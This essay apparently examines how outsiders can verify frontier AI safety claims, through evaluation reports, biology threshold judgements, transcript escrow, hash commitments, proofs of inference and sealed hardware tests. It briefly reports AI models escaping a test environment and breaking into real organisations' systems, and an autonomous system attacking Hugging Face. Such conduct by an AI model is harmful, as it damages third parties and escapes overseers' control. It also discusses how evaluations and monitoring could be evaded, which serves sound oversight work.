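*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* focuses on that last step. It describes an "evidential inversion" in which researchers often disclose less when a safety claim about advanced models matters more, the reverse of what happens in most of machine learning. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, but a finding that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons may come with a paragraph of prose and no protocol.

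Under the proposal, a benchmark result reported on its own would need no special treatment. But if the abstract or conclusion uses the result to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, has adequate safeguards or is fit for release, the authors would have to submit a "claim inventory". For each such claim, they would state its scope, the materials a reviewer would need, how much they are willing to disclose, and any uncertainty from elicitation or changes to the checkpoint.

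The proposal would bar threshold claims that rest on evidence too sensitive even for confidential review. This would be strict for biology, where a realistic test may itself contain hazardous information. The proposal's own example of such evidence is a working test of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The strictness seems right for a scientific paper, since reviewers would otherwise endorse something they had not seen. But NeurIPS has no power over system cards, which companies publish themselves. For those, confidential review by a government institute would probably do more good than a conference rule.

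### Do company reports support their conclusions?

Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety work, argued in mid-2025 that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. His main complaint was that the companies published scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety.

OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implied that they could not do so yet. Its o3 model did well enough on one of four biology tests that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain what still separated o3 from a dangerous model. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude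 Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

The cyberattack results varied more. DeepMind's model scored low enough to suggest that it was not dangerous, though the company didn't state its thresholds. One of Anthropic's key tests for Opus 4 used three simulated networks, and the older Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 had "achieved generally higher performance" on all three.

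One commenter on the critique defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that existing tests do not require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a model with an excellent score may still do poorly at real work. This is reasonable, and many people who use AI at work would recognise the problem. But if the argument is correct, a high score is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous, and a company needs other evidence that its model is not. The company should also give this argument in its report instead of leaving readers to supply it.

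The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. That omission is more serious for claims that a model can do something than for claims that it cannot, because a model that has seen the answers should score higher. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a public technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside institutes. According to the same paper, outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety findings, because the company had redacted key sections and relied heavily on its own methods.

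Anthropic's more recent reports answer some of Stein-Perlman's complaints. The Mythos 5.1 card gives the scales that experts used for their ratings and the scores that Anthropic would consider notable. On two long virology tasks, for example, the threshold for a notable score was 0.80, and the model got 0.81 and 0.87.

Anthropic has also stopped claiming that its strongest models fall below CB-1, its lower biology threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 can do this, but it treats the model as if it could and relies on safeguards such as automatic filters, restricted access and protection against theft of the weights. A developer that assumes its model has an ability no longer has to prove that the model lacks it, but must show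 that its safeguards work.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic still claims that its model does not reach its higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the definition in the Mythos 5.1 card, a model crosses this threshold if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model's help instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the threshold had been updated shortly before, so this judgement may not be directly comparable with older ones.

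In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the model's system card. Teams had 16 hours to complete a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have done it in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

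These results show that the model helped a lot. The evidence that it remains below the threshold is the quality of the plans and the model's mistakes. No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The best report came from a team of phage experts, which suggests that specialist knowledge still made a difference.

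The exercise for Mythos 5.1 was less reassuring on that last point. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' reports apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. With only five teams, all using the model, the exercise couldn't show how either group compared with the world-leading specialists mentioned in the definition of CB-2.

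Anthropic also had experts red-team Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert had yet given any model that score. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. This disagreement suggests that the ratings depend partly on who uses the model and what they ask. Reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

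The Mythos 5.2 exercise may have understated the danger. The threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could work for months, while the participants had 16 hours. Teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model, and a determined group would fix those. The sample was also small. Even if all 16 people in a scenario had worked alone and failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 17%, and because they worked in teams, there were fewer than 16 independent attempts.

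Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, although he disputed Anthropic's separate judgement about automated research. He considered the biology results a modest improvement and thought such a small step was unlikely to have made the model dangerous. But he asked what higher number would have crossed the threshold. This is a good question because the graders' estimate of the time saved had nearly doubled without changing the conclusion.

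He also doubted that the method would warn of a sudden jump in ability. He expected that someone would eventually find a way around the typical failures of these models. If the main obstacle is poor judgement, a better scaffold that checks the model's ideas against the literature might remove much of it without new training. Testing the model in its current scaffold would not reveal this beforehand.

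Anthropic's judgement was probably correct, given the low feasibility scores and the kinds of mistakes the model made. The judgement would deserve more confidence if the company had stated in advance what would count against it. For instance, Anthropic could have said it would treat the threshold as crossed if any team without a leading specialist scored 7 out of 10 for feasibility, or if two experts independently gave the model a 4. It could also have given one team several weeks and technical support, to see whether the plans improved with time.

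Outsiders could check only part of the judgement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, but its biology safeguards would interfere with a serious test. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Those that Anthropic accepted could test one of its main reasons for the judgement without doing weapons-related work, by checking whether the model also misjudges the novelty of ideas in their own field. They would have had an interest in reporting what they found, since such mistakes waste a laboratory's time. A model used only inside the company would have no outside users to run this test.

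## Can transcripts be sealed now and checked later?

With full transcripts, readers could answer many of the questions that published results leave open, such as how far Alpöge steered Claude towards the Riemann proof. Companies seldom publish them, because a transcript can contain hazardous biological information, an unpatched software flaw or a method that rivals would like to copy. Much of this material becomes less sensitive over time. A company could therefore seal a transcript now, in a way that would reveal any later change, and let someone check it once the danger has passed.

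Under transcript escrow, a third party would hold the records and open them only under agreed conditions. As of early December 2026, no AI developer or evaluator had publicly adopted such a scheme, and no law required one. But other fields use most of the scheme's parts, and Anthropic has tried one of them on a large scale.

### What to deposit, and who may open it

For each attempt at a task, including failed and crashed ones, the deposit should include the prompts, everything the model wrote, every tool call and its result, any advice staff gave the model, the settings, and the start and finish times. It should also identify the checkpoint and the scaffold. The deposit would fit on an ordinary hard drive, since even a hundred thousand attempts of a million tokens each would take up only around 400 gigabytes.

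Researchers can use old transcripts to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the next day staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had known that the environment was online. But Anthropic held the transcripts, so outsiders had to trust that the set was complete and unaltered. The company said it was discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts.

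In an escrow, one outside body could hold the encrypted files and another the key, so neither could read them alone. This matters because a collection of dangerous transcripts would attract thieves. The agreement should specify who may open the files, such as a named auditor, a regulator or a court, and under what conditions. These could include a fixed date, a serious incident, a formal dispute over a published claim, or a random audit. If the developer can veto the opening, the escrow adds little. The records should be kept for at least as long as anyone relies on the claim, which for a safety claim means as long as the model is in use.

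Businesses have long used a similar arrangement for software. The supplier deposits a program's source code with an agent, who releases it to a customer that depends on the program if the supplier goes bankrupt. A deposit can be incomplete or out of date, so some customers pay the agent to check that the code builds a working program. A transcript escrow would need the same kind of check, since nobody may look at the files for years.

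### Hash commitments and hash trees

A company can also fix a record without giving it to anyone. It does this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. The company proceeds as follows:

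1. It puts the transcript in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through the hash function.
3. It publishes the resulting code, called a commitment, and keeps the file secret.
4. Later it releases the file, including the random string. Anyone can hash the file again and compare the codes.

The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the sealed text. If a company sealed only the sentence "The model solved 7 of 100 tasks", an outsider who guessed the wording could hash all 101 possible versions in less than a second and see which one matched.

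A hash tree extends the method to many transcripts, so that the company can open some for an auditor and leave the rest sealed. With eight transcripts, the company hashes each one, joins the eight codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four codes. It repeats this to get two codes and then one, called the root, which it publishes along with the number of transcripts. To open the third transcript, the company hands over that file and three codes: one each for the fourth transcript, the first pair and the last four transcripts. The auditor uses these to recalculate the root. If the result matches the published root, the transcript was in the sealed set. For 141,006 transcripts, the auditor would need only 18 codes for each one opened.

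The auditor should choose records at random after the company publishes the root, and count any refusal to open a record as a fault. Suppose 5% of the records are faulty, perhaps because the grader accepted a wrong answer or a prompt contained an undisclosed hint. A sample of 60 will include at least one faulty record about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The size of the archive makes almost no difference. If only 1% of the records are faulty, the auditor needs about 300 for the same chance of finding one.

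Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents Anthropic discovered involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 60 runs would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of the six, and an auditor would have had to open about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. To check a company's claim that its model never did something, an auditor needs to search the whole archive, as Anthropic did.

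### False and missing records

A hash can show that a transcript has not changed since it was sealed, but not that the transcript is genuine, because an invented transcript can be hashed just as well as a real one. A hash also does not show that the set of transcripts is complete. A company could run a test ten times and seal only the best run. It could also seal ten conflicting predictions about its next model and later open only the one that came true.

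Drug companies could run many trials and publish only the favourable ones, so since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Many results still appear late or not at all, but readers can now see which registered trials are missing results. An AI developer that preregisters its tests could likewise give each run a serial number and later account for every number. Registration alone is weaker protection here, though, because a model test can take an afternoon and leave no outside witnesses, whereas hospitals and patients know that a clinical trial took place.

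An auditor could look for unregistered runs by comparing the register with the computing cluster's logs or the cloud provider's bills. If a developer registers 300 attempts that each use eight chips for two hours, the total should be 4,800 chip-hours. If the log shows 9,600 for the same project, the developer has to explain the other half. This comparison could expose a large number of hidden runs but probably not a small number. Fifty extra attempts would use 800 chip-hours, which is about half a minute of work for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The comparison works better when tests run on separate machines, as the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reviewed did. Bills from an outside company are also more convincing than the developer's own logs.

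A third party should record when it receives each hash, because a developer could otherwise create a hash today and claim that it dates from last spring. The timestamp shows only that the transcript existed by then, so the developer should send each hash as soon as a run ends, to leave little time for editing. An auditor with access to the checkpoint could also rerun a few attempts to see whether the model produces similar output. Cryptographic proofs about the model's computation might one day replace this check.

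### The Mythos Preview commitments

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It could not safely support this claim in public because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. On April 7, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and attack demonstrations. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which "could be empty".

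On July 17, all 15 were still sealed. That did not necessarily break Anthropic's promise, because the deadline for a flaw it reported on the day of the post was August 20.

The company has since applied the method to far more flaws. Its public ledger, started in May, contained 7,349 hashes on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629. It does not say how many hashes it has opened in total. The ledger uses a longer type of hash than the April post, so readers cannot look up the original 15 hashes in it.

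Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) sets rules that address some weaknesses of hashing. Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding, so it cannot quietly drop its mistakes. When the period for confidential disclosure ends, it publishes the underlying file so that anyone can check it. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before then, readers see only the hash and the date, and cannot tell whether it was correcting a typing error or had reported a flaw that did not exist. The list of what goes into each file does not mention a random string. This omission probably does little harm here, because an outsider would have to guess a long technical description word for word, but it would be serious for a test score, which is much easier to guess.

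The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. Outsiders can be sure only that a file existed by the day its hash appeared in public. An independent timestamp would fix this at almost no cost.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has checked the ledger twice. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found in June that ten entries were still sealed after the 90 days Anthropic generally allows. Garrity also pointed out that Anthropic's policy was unclear about when the waiting period ends. In one place the company said it aimed to publish after 90 days or when a fix came out, whichever was earlier. In another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a fix before giving full technical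 details.

By September the ledger had 2,736 entries. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 245 that it had withdrawn, while the company's summary listed 421 as fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so a finding's stated reveal date was not always the day readers could first see it. In November the company lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

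These look like bookkeeping errors rather than signs that Anthropic invented its findings. Outside maintainers have made hundreds of fixes, which is strong evidence, even without the hashes, that many of the flaws are real. The hashes add a way to check that Anthropic had a particular finding by a certain date and did not rewrite it afterwards.

The hashes add much less to the claim about the model, because Anthropic seals descriptions of flaws and not the transcripts of how Claude found them. Carlini and colleagues state that the model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first prompt, but a reader who opened every file in the ledger still could not check this. The files do not cover failed attempts either. In one search, Anthropic made about 1,000 runs for a little under $20,000, and the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. Anthropic disclosed both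 figures. If it had disclosed only the second, a hash tree over all the transcripts would have revealed the other runs, but opening the hash of that one report would not.

### The withheld cryptographic findings

The same problem arose with more at stake on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the government and restricted access to them, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

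The statement contains a boast about what the models can do and a reassurance about how much harm could follow, and outsiders can check neither. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses merely undermine some assumptions or break the standards completely. Without those details, people online speculated about increasingly dire outcomes, and some feared that banks would be exposed within days or weeks.

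There are good reasons to believe the companies found something. Two rivals reported similar discoveries, the government mentioned them in its own announcement, and both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography years earlier than planned. A company would be unlikely to do that for a publicity stunt. But this evidence is consistent with either a modest weakness or a grave one, and it doesn't show how much of the work the models did.

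Each company could publish a hash of its findings and transcripts today, including a random string so that the hash would not help attackers. The hash would show that the company had made the discovery by that date, but not exactly when. The joint statement contains no such hash. Publishing one would not convince anyone now, but it would make a false or exaggerated claim riskier if the companies also committed to releasing the hashed material later.

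Choosing when to open the transcripts is difficult. The companies could wait until most organisations have replaced the affected cryptography, or until someone else publishes the same weaknesses. Even then, an attacker who had recorded encrypted messages years earlier might be able to use the released files to read them. The companies might therefore have to keep the mathematics sealed for decades, while opening the parts of the transcripts that show how much help the models had.

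For the public to have usable evidence sooner, a few trusted experts would have to read the findings in confidence. One candidate is the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose a broken system. Several of them have already done something similar with a different set of results, about the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. Anthropic showed them those results on November 16, and two weeks later they published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which explained that the new attack was far from practical and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to those results. The only outsiders they mention telling about the weaknesses are in the US government.

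Reviewers of the withheld findings could publish a few sentences, without naming the affected standards, on whether the mathematics is correct, whether "not an immediate threat" is a fair description, and how much of the work the model did, according to the transcripts. They should also publish the hash of the files they read, so that if the files become public, anyone can check that the reviewers saw the same ones. The group should be small, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The companies should not be able to edit the group's verdict.

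In principle, a cryptographic proof could convince the public without any reviewers. In March 2026 Google announced a secret quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption and supported the claim with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that outside researchers soon found they could also use the first version of Google's proof system to prove false claims. Google corrected it in mid-April, but the algorithm had stayed secret for only a few days.

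## Can cryptography prove a result without giving access?

Testing an unreleased model raises the double secrecy problem, in which the developer and the examiner each have something to keep secret. The developer won't hand over the weights, because anyone who has them can copy the model. The examiner may not want to hand over the test, because the developer could train on the questions, and some tests of dangerous abilities contain hazardous or classified material. Usually one side gives up some secrecy. When ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on its private puzzles, the model presumably ran on OpenAI's computers. If so, ARC Prize had to trust OpenAI not to keep the puzzles, and readers had to trust that the answers came from the model OpenAI had named.

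Two technologies could replace some of this trust. A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a developer prove that a specific model produced a specific reply without revealing the weights. Secure hardware lets the developer and the tester run a secret model on a secret test and release only the score.

### Proving that a model gave a reply

Inference means running a trained model. A proof of inference takes four steps:

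1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, much like the hashes that Anthropic publishes for its software flaws.
2. The examiner sends a question. The developer runs the model, returns the reply and records the calculation that led to it.
3. The developer's computers turn this record into a proof that the calculation used the committed weights, followed the published rules and produced that reply.
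4. The examiner runs a small program on an ordinary computer. The program takes the commitment, the question, the reply and the proof, and either accepts or rejects them.

Checking a calculation can take far less computation than repeating it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two grids of numbers, A and B, gives a third grid, C, where each grid has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. The schoolbook method of multiplying A by B takes 125 billion multiplications. The examiner can instead choose a random column of 5,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes 75 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail the check. Proof systems for AI models use more elaborate checks, which also hide the grids. They derive the random choices from a hash of what the developer has already committed to, so the developer cannot pick convenient ones.

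Proofs with these properties are known as zkSNARKs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposed using them to certify test scores and demonstrated the idea on several kinds of model, the most advanced being small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). It also described how users could challenge a provider to show that it was still running the weights that had earned the score. By late 2025, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had adapted a DeepSeek language model for such proofs.

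### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, since a routing service might substitute a cheaper one. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token.

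The fullest public summary of the technical report is a Chinese news article, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026). The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare, and Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it then covers roughly 16 million requests. Each request can contain up to 1,024 tokens. On a single H100, a widely used AI chip, one proof takes about 58 seconds, but a batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, which is about nine seconds per proof, or roughly 110 tokens per second. Each proof is about 19 MB, and an examiner can check it in 17 seconds without a GPU.

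VerInf, an earlier open-source system, also produced a proof for Llama 4 Maverick. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours, and checking the proof took another 17.7 hours. VerInf ran on a much smaller machine than FlashProve and proved a somewhat different task, so their times are not directly comparable. But its proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times the size of one of FlashProve's.

Proving still takes a lot of GPU time. FlashProve used about 72 times as much as ordinary software needed to process the same requests, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. According to 孙, the comparison covers only the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Models read many tokens at once but write them one at a time, which takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio should be lower for long replies.

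Other limits matter more for capability claims:

- **Length.** A prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. A developer cannot get round this by cutting a long transcript into pieces, because each token depends on everything before it.
- **Choice of words.** FlashProve checks that a token was the model's highest-scoring choice. Developers often have a model choose at random among likely tokens, and a proof would then have to cover the random numbers too.
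- **Arithmetic.** The proof covers a compressed version of the model that uses whole numbers. Most servers use other number formats, and a small rounding difference can tip a close choice between two words.
- **Tokens checked.** In the main test, each proof covered only the first token after the prompt. When the team checked every token of the reply instead, the time did not measurably increase, so this limit is the easiest to remove.

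The software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a false claim should almost never pass. But the system exists as a paper, a Lean description and running code, and Anthropic does not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

FlashProve also solves only half of the double secrecy problem. It hides the weights, but the developer has to see the question to answer it. An examiner could retire each question after one use, which is practical for arithmetic puzzles but wasteful for research problems that took experts weeks to write.

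### The cost of proving a whole run

If a later version removed the length limit, a developer could prove an entire benchmark or a long agent task. The estimates below assume that proofs still cover 110 tokens per second, that an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, and that every 1,024 tokens add 18.78 MB of proof. The first row uses GPQA-Diamond, with each question and answer short enough for FlashProve today. The next two use the token counts from the o3 preview's runs on 100 ARC-AGI puzzles.

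The last row is based on Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that several dozen agents wrote 6 billion tokens over 11 days.

| Run | Tokens | H100 time | Cost | Size of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, short answers | 0.2 million | 33 minutes | $2 | 4 GB |
| ARC-AGI, lower budget | 33.5 million | 85 hours | $250 | 0.6 TB |
| ARC-AGI, higher budget | 5.7 billion | 14,400 hours | $43,000 | 105 TB |
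| Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion | 15,200 hours | $45,000 | 110 TB |

These cost estimates are probably too low for a leading model. If it had ten times as many active parameters as Llama 4 Maverick, each token might cost ten times as much to prove. The Fermat figure also leaves out what the agents read, such as error messages from Lean. If they read ten tokens for each one they wrote, the two adjustments would raise the cost to around $5 million, before counting the extra work that long contexts require. The file size estimates are probably too high, because proofs of this kind grow more slowly than the calculations they cover.

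A company might pay $5 million to support a famous result with a cryptographic proof. OpenAI put the cost of its Navier–Stokes solution in the millions, so the cryptographic proof could cost about as much as the discovery. For routine claims, a developer could commit to all its transcripts and prove only a random sample that an auditor picks afterwards. Proving 60 passages with 100,000 tokens of context each would take about 15 hours on one H100 and cost around $45 on the table's assumptions. The sample would probably reveal a developer that had used a different model for 5% of the work, but would probably miss a single decisive passage that a person had written.

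Sampling can also make each proof faster to produce. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, record the steps of a calculation in a hash tree and open only randomly chosen paths through it. On models as large as Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The guarantee is weaker, because a provider who alters a small part of the calculation has some chance of escaping detection. The examiner also sees the values that the provider opens.

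### Sealing the model and the test in one machine

Secure hardware can protect both the model's weights and the test questions. Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running there. For a sealed test, the developer and examiner would first inspect and agree on a program that loads the model, gives it the test questions, grades the answers and releases only a score. Once an attestation confirmed that the machine was running exactly that code, the developer would send the encrypted weights and the examiner would send the encrypted test. The machine would then sign the score, along with hashes of the weights and questions.

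OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has worked on audits of this kind, which one of its researchers described at a May 2026 meeting covered in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The largest real-world figures, though, come from companies that use secure hardware to keep customers' prompts private. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that one such company, Phala, handled about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from the model marketplace OpenRouter in the month before November 11. To prove that much traffic, FlashProve would need 4,200 to 7,900 H100s running at 110 tokens per second each. Secure hardware is therefore already practical at volumes that would be very expensive to cover with cryptographic proofs.

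Events that same month showed how the protection can fail. A researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. At another provider, NEAR AI, the hardware worked as designed, but the code inside it was flawed. NEAR AI had never set a password on a control that could run new code, and an attacker reached it through a second bug between November 6 and 8.

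An attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is safe. In a sealed test, a similar bug could let the developer read the questions or the examiner copy the weights. Volunteers had reviewed NEAR AI's software and noticed the missing password in August, but missed the two steps the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services depend on. A program that only runs a test could be much smaller than a commercial service, and so easier to inspect.

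The more serious weakness is that both sides have to trust the chip maker. If the maker mishandled its keys or cooperated with one side, someone could forge a certificate for code that never ran. Rival governments might not accept certificates from each other's chip companies. *AViD Workshop 2026* also warns that current designs give limited protection against skilled physical attacks, which is a problem when the developer owns the machine and has physical access to it. Current designs are also poorly suited to the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory, so the unreleased models of most interest are among the hardest to test this way.

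Large companies already use attestation internally. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes Google's rule for its private AI service, under which a machine gets its credentials only after its certificate matches "internal reference values". This check protects Google's own system, but outsiders can't learn anything from a match unless they can see those values and the code behind them.

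A trusted party could also run the model again and compare the replies. Replies often differ slightly between runs because of rounding, and Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues developed a method for distinguishing these differences from tampering. The rerun requires the weights, so the developer would still have to trust somebody with them or do the rerun inside secure hardware.

### Google's proof for a secret algorithm

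Google's proof for its secret quantum attack algorithm is a partial precedent. Google wanted to show, without publishing instructions for the attack, how small a quantum computer could carry it out. An ordinary program can test parts of such an algorithm and count the resources it needs, so Google could prove the claim without owning a large enough quantum computer.

Outsiders found the flaw that let people prove false claims because they could examine the proof system. A less closely studied proof might have looked valid for years, which is a reason to take the possible mismatch between FlashProve's paper and its code seriously. A proof also doesn't keep a method secret for long, since convincing evidence that a better method exists gives rivals a reason to look for it.

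AI developers could copy Google's approach for some of their results. Anthropic could in principle prove that one of its sealed files contains a working attack on a certain program, without revealing the attack. This would give readers more evidence than a hash, but it wouldn't show whether Claude found the attack. Google didn't face this problem because its claim was about the algorithm, regardless of who devised it. To link a secret attack to a model, Anthropic would also need a proof of inference for the whole transcript, and the transcript would usually be far too long for FlashProve.

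### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of inference would have prevented some of the confusion over o3. If OpenAI had published a commitment with its December 2024 scores and another with the model it released in April 2025, anyone could have seen at once that the weights were different. But a proof could not have shown whether OpenAI had trained on the FrontierMath problems it owned, and it would have certified answers even to problems that later turned out to contain errors.

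The proof also doesn't show whether the model had help from tools or people, because it takes everything the model reads as given, including search results and messages from other programs. If a mathematician typed a decisive idea into a file that the model then opened, the proof would still be valid. An examiner might notice the hint by reading the whole transcript, but not by seeing only a score from a sealed machine.

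Anthropic suggests that developers could support a claim that a model cannot do something by proving that attempts took place. For example, a developer could prove that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software change without finding a flaw. On the table's assumptions, this proof would cost about $8, and it would stop the developer from inventing tests it never ran. It would not show that the developer had tried hard to elicit the ability, because a million tokens from a badly prompted model with no tools would produce an equally valid proof. It also would not rule out another run, which the developer chose not to prove, in which the model did find a flaw.

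The choice of model is even harder to check. A commitment fixes one set of weights, but a developer that wants to look safe could commit to a weaker checkpoint than the one its researchers use. Customers of a public model could demand proofs that their replies come from the tested weights, but an unreleased model has no customers to demand them. A regulator could require commitments to every model in internal use, but the developer would draw up the list. To check that the list was complete, someone would need to see which models the company's staff were running.

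## How far can outsiders rely on evaluators working inside?

An embedded evaluator could notice a checkpoint missing from such a list. Evaluators inside a company can see which models employees use, ask how a test went, and compare what the company publishes with what it writes internally. They can also start earlier than outside testers, who have usually received the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

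Readers depend on the inside evaluators' account of what they saw, and the developer usually has some control over that account. METR's recent work at Anthropic is the best test so far of how much that control matters.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study involved about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

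Anthropic shared much more data than outsiders normally see: measurements from its training runs, the compute it spent on each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model.

METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress may have been slower on messier work, where success is hard even to define.

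The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

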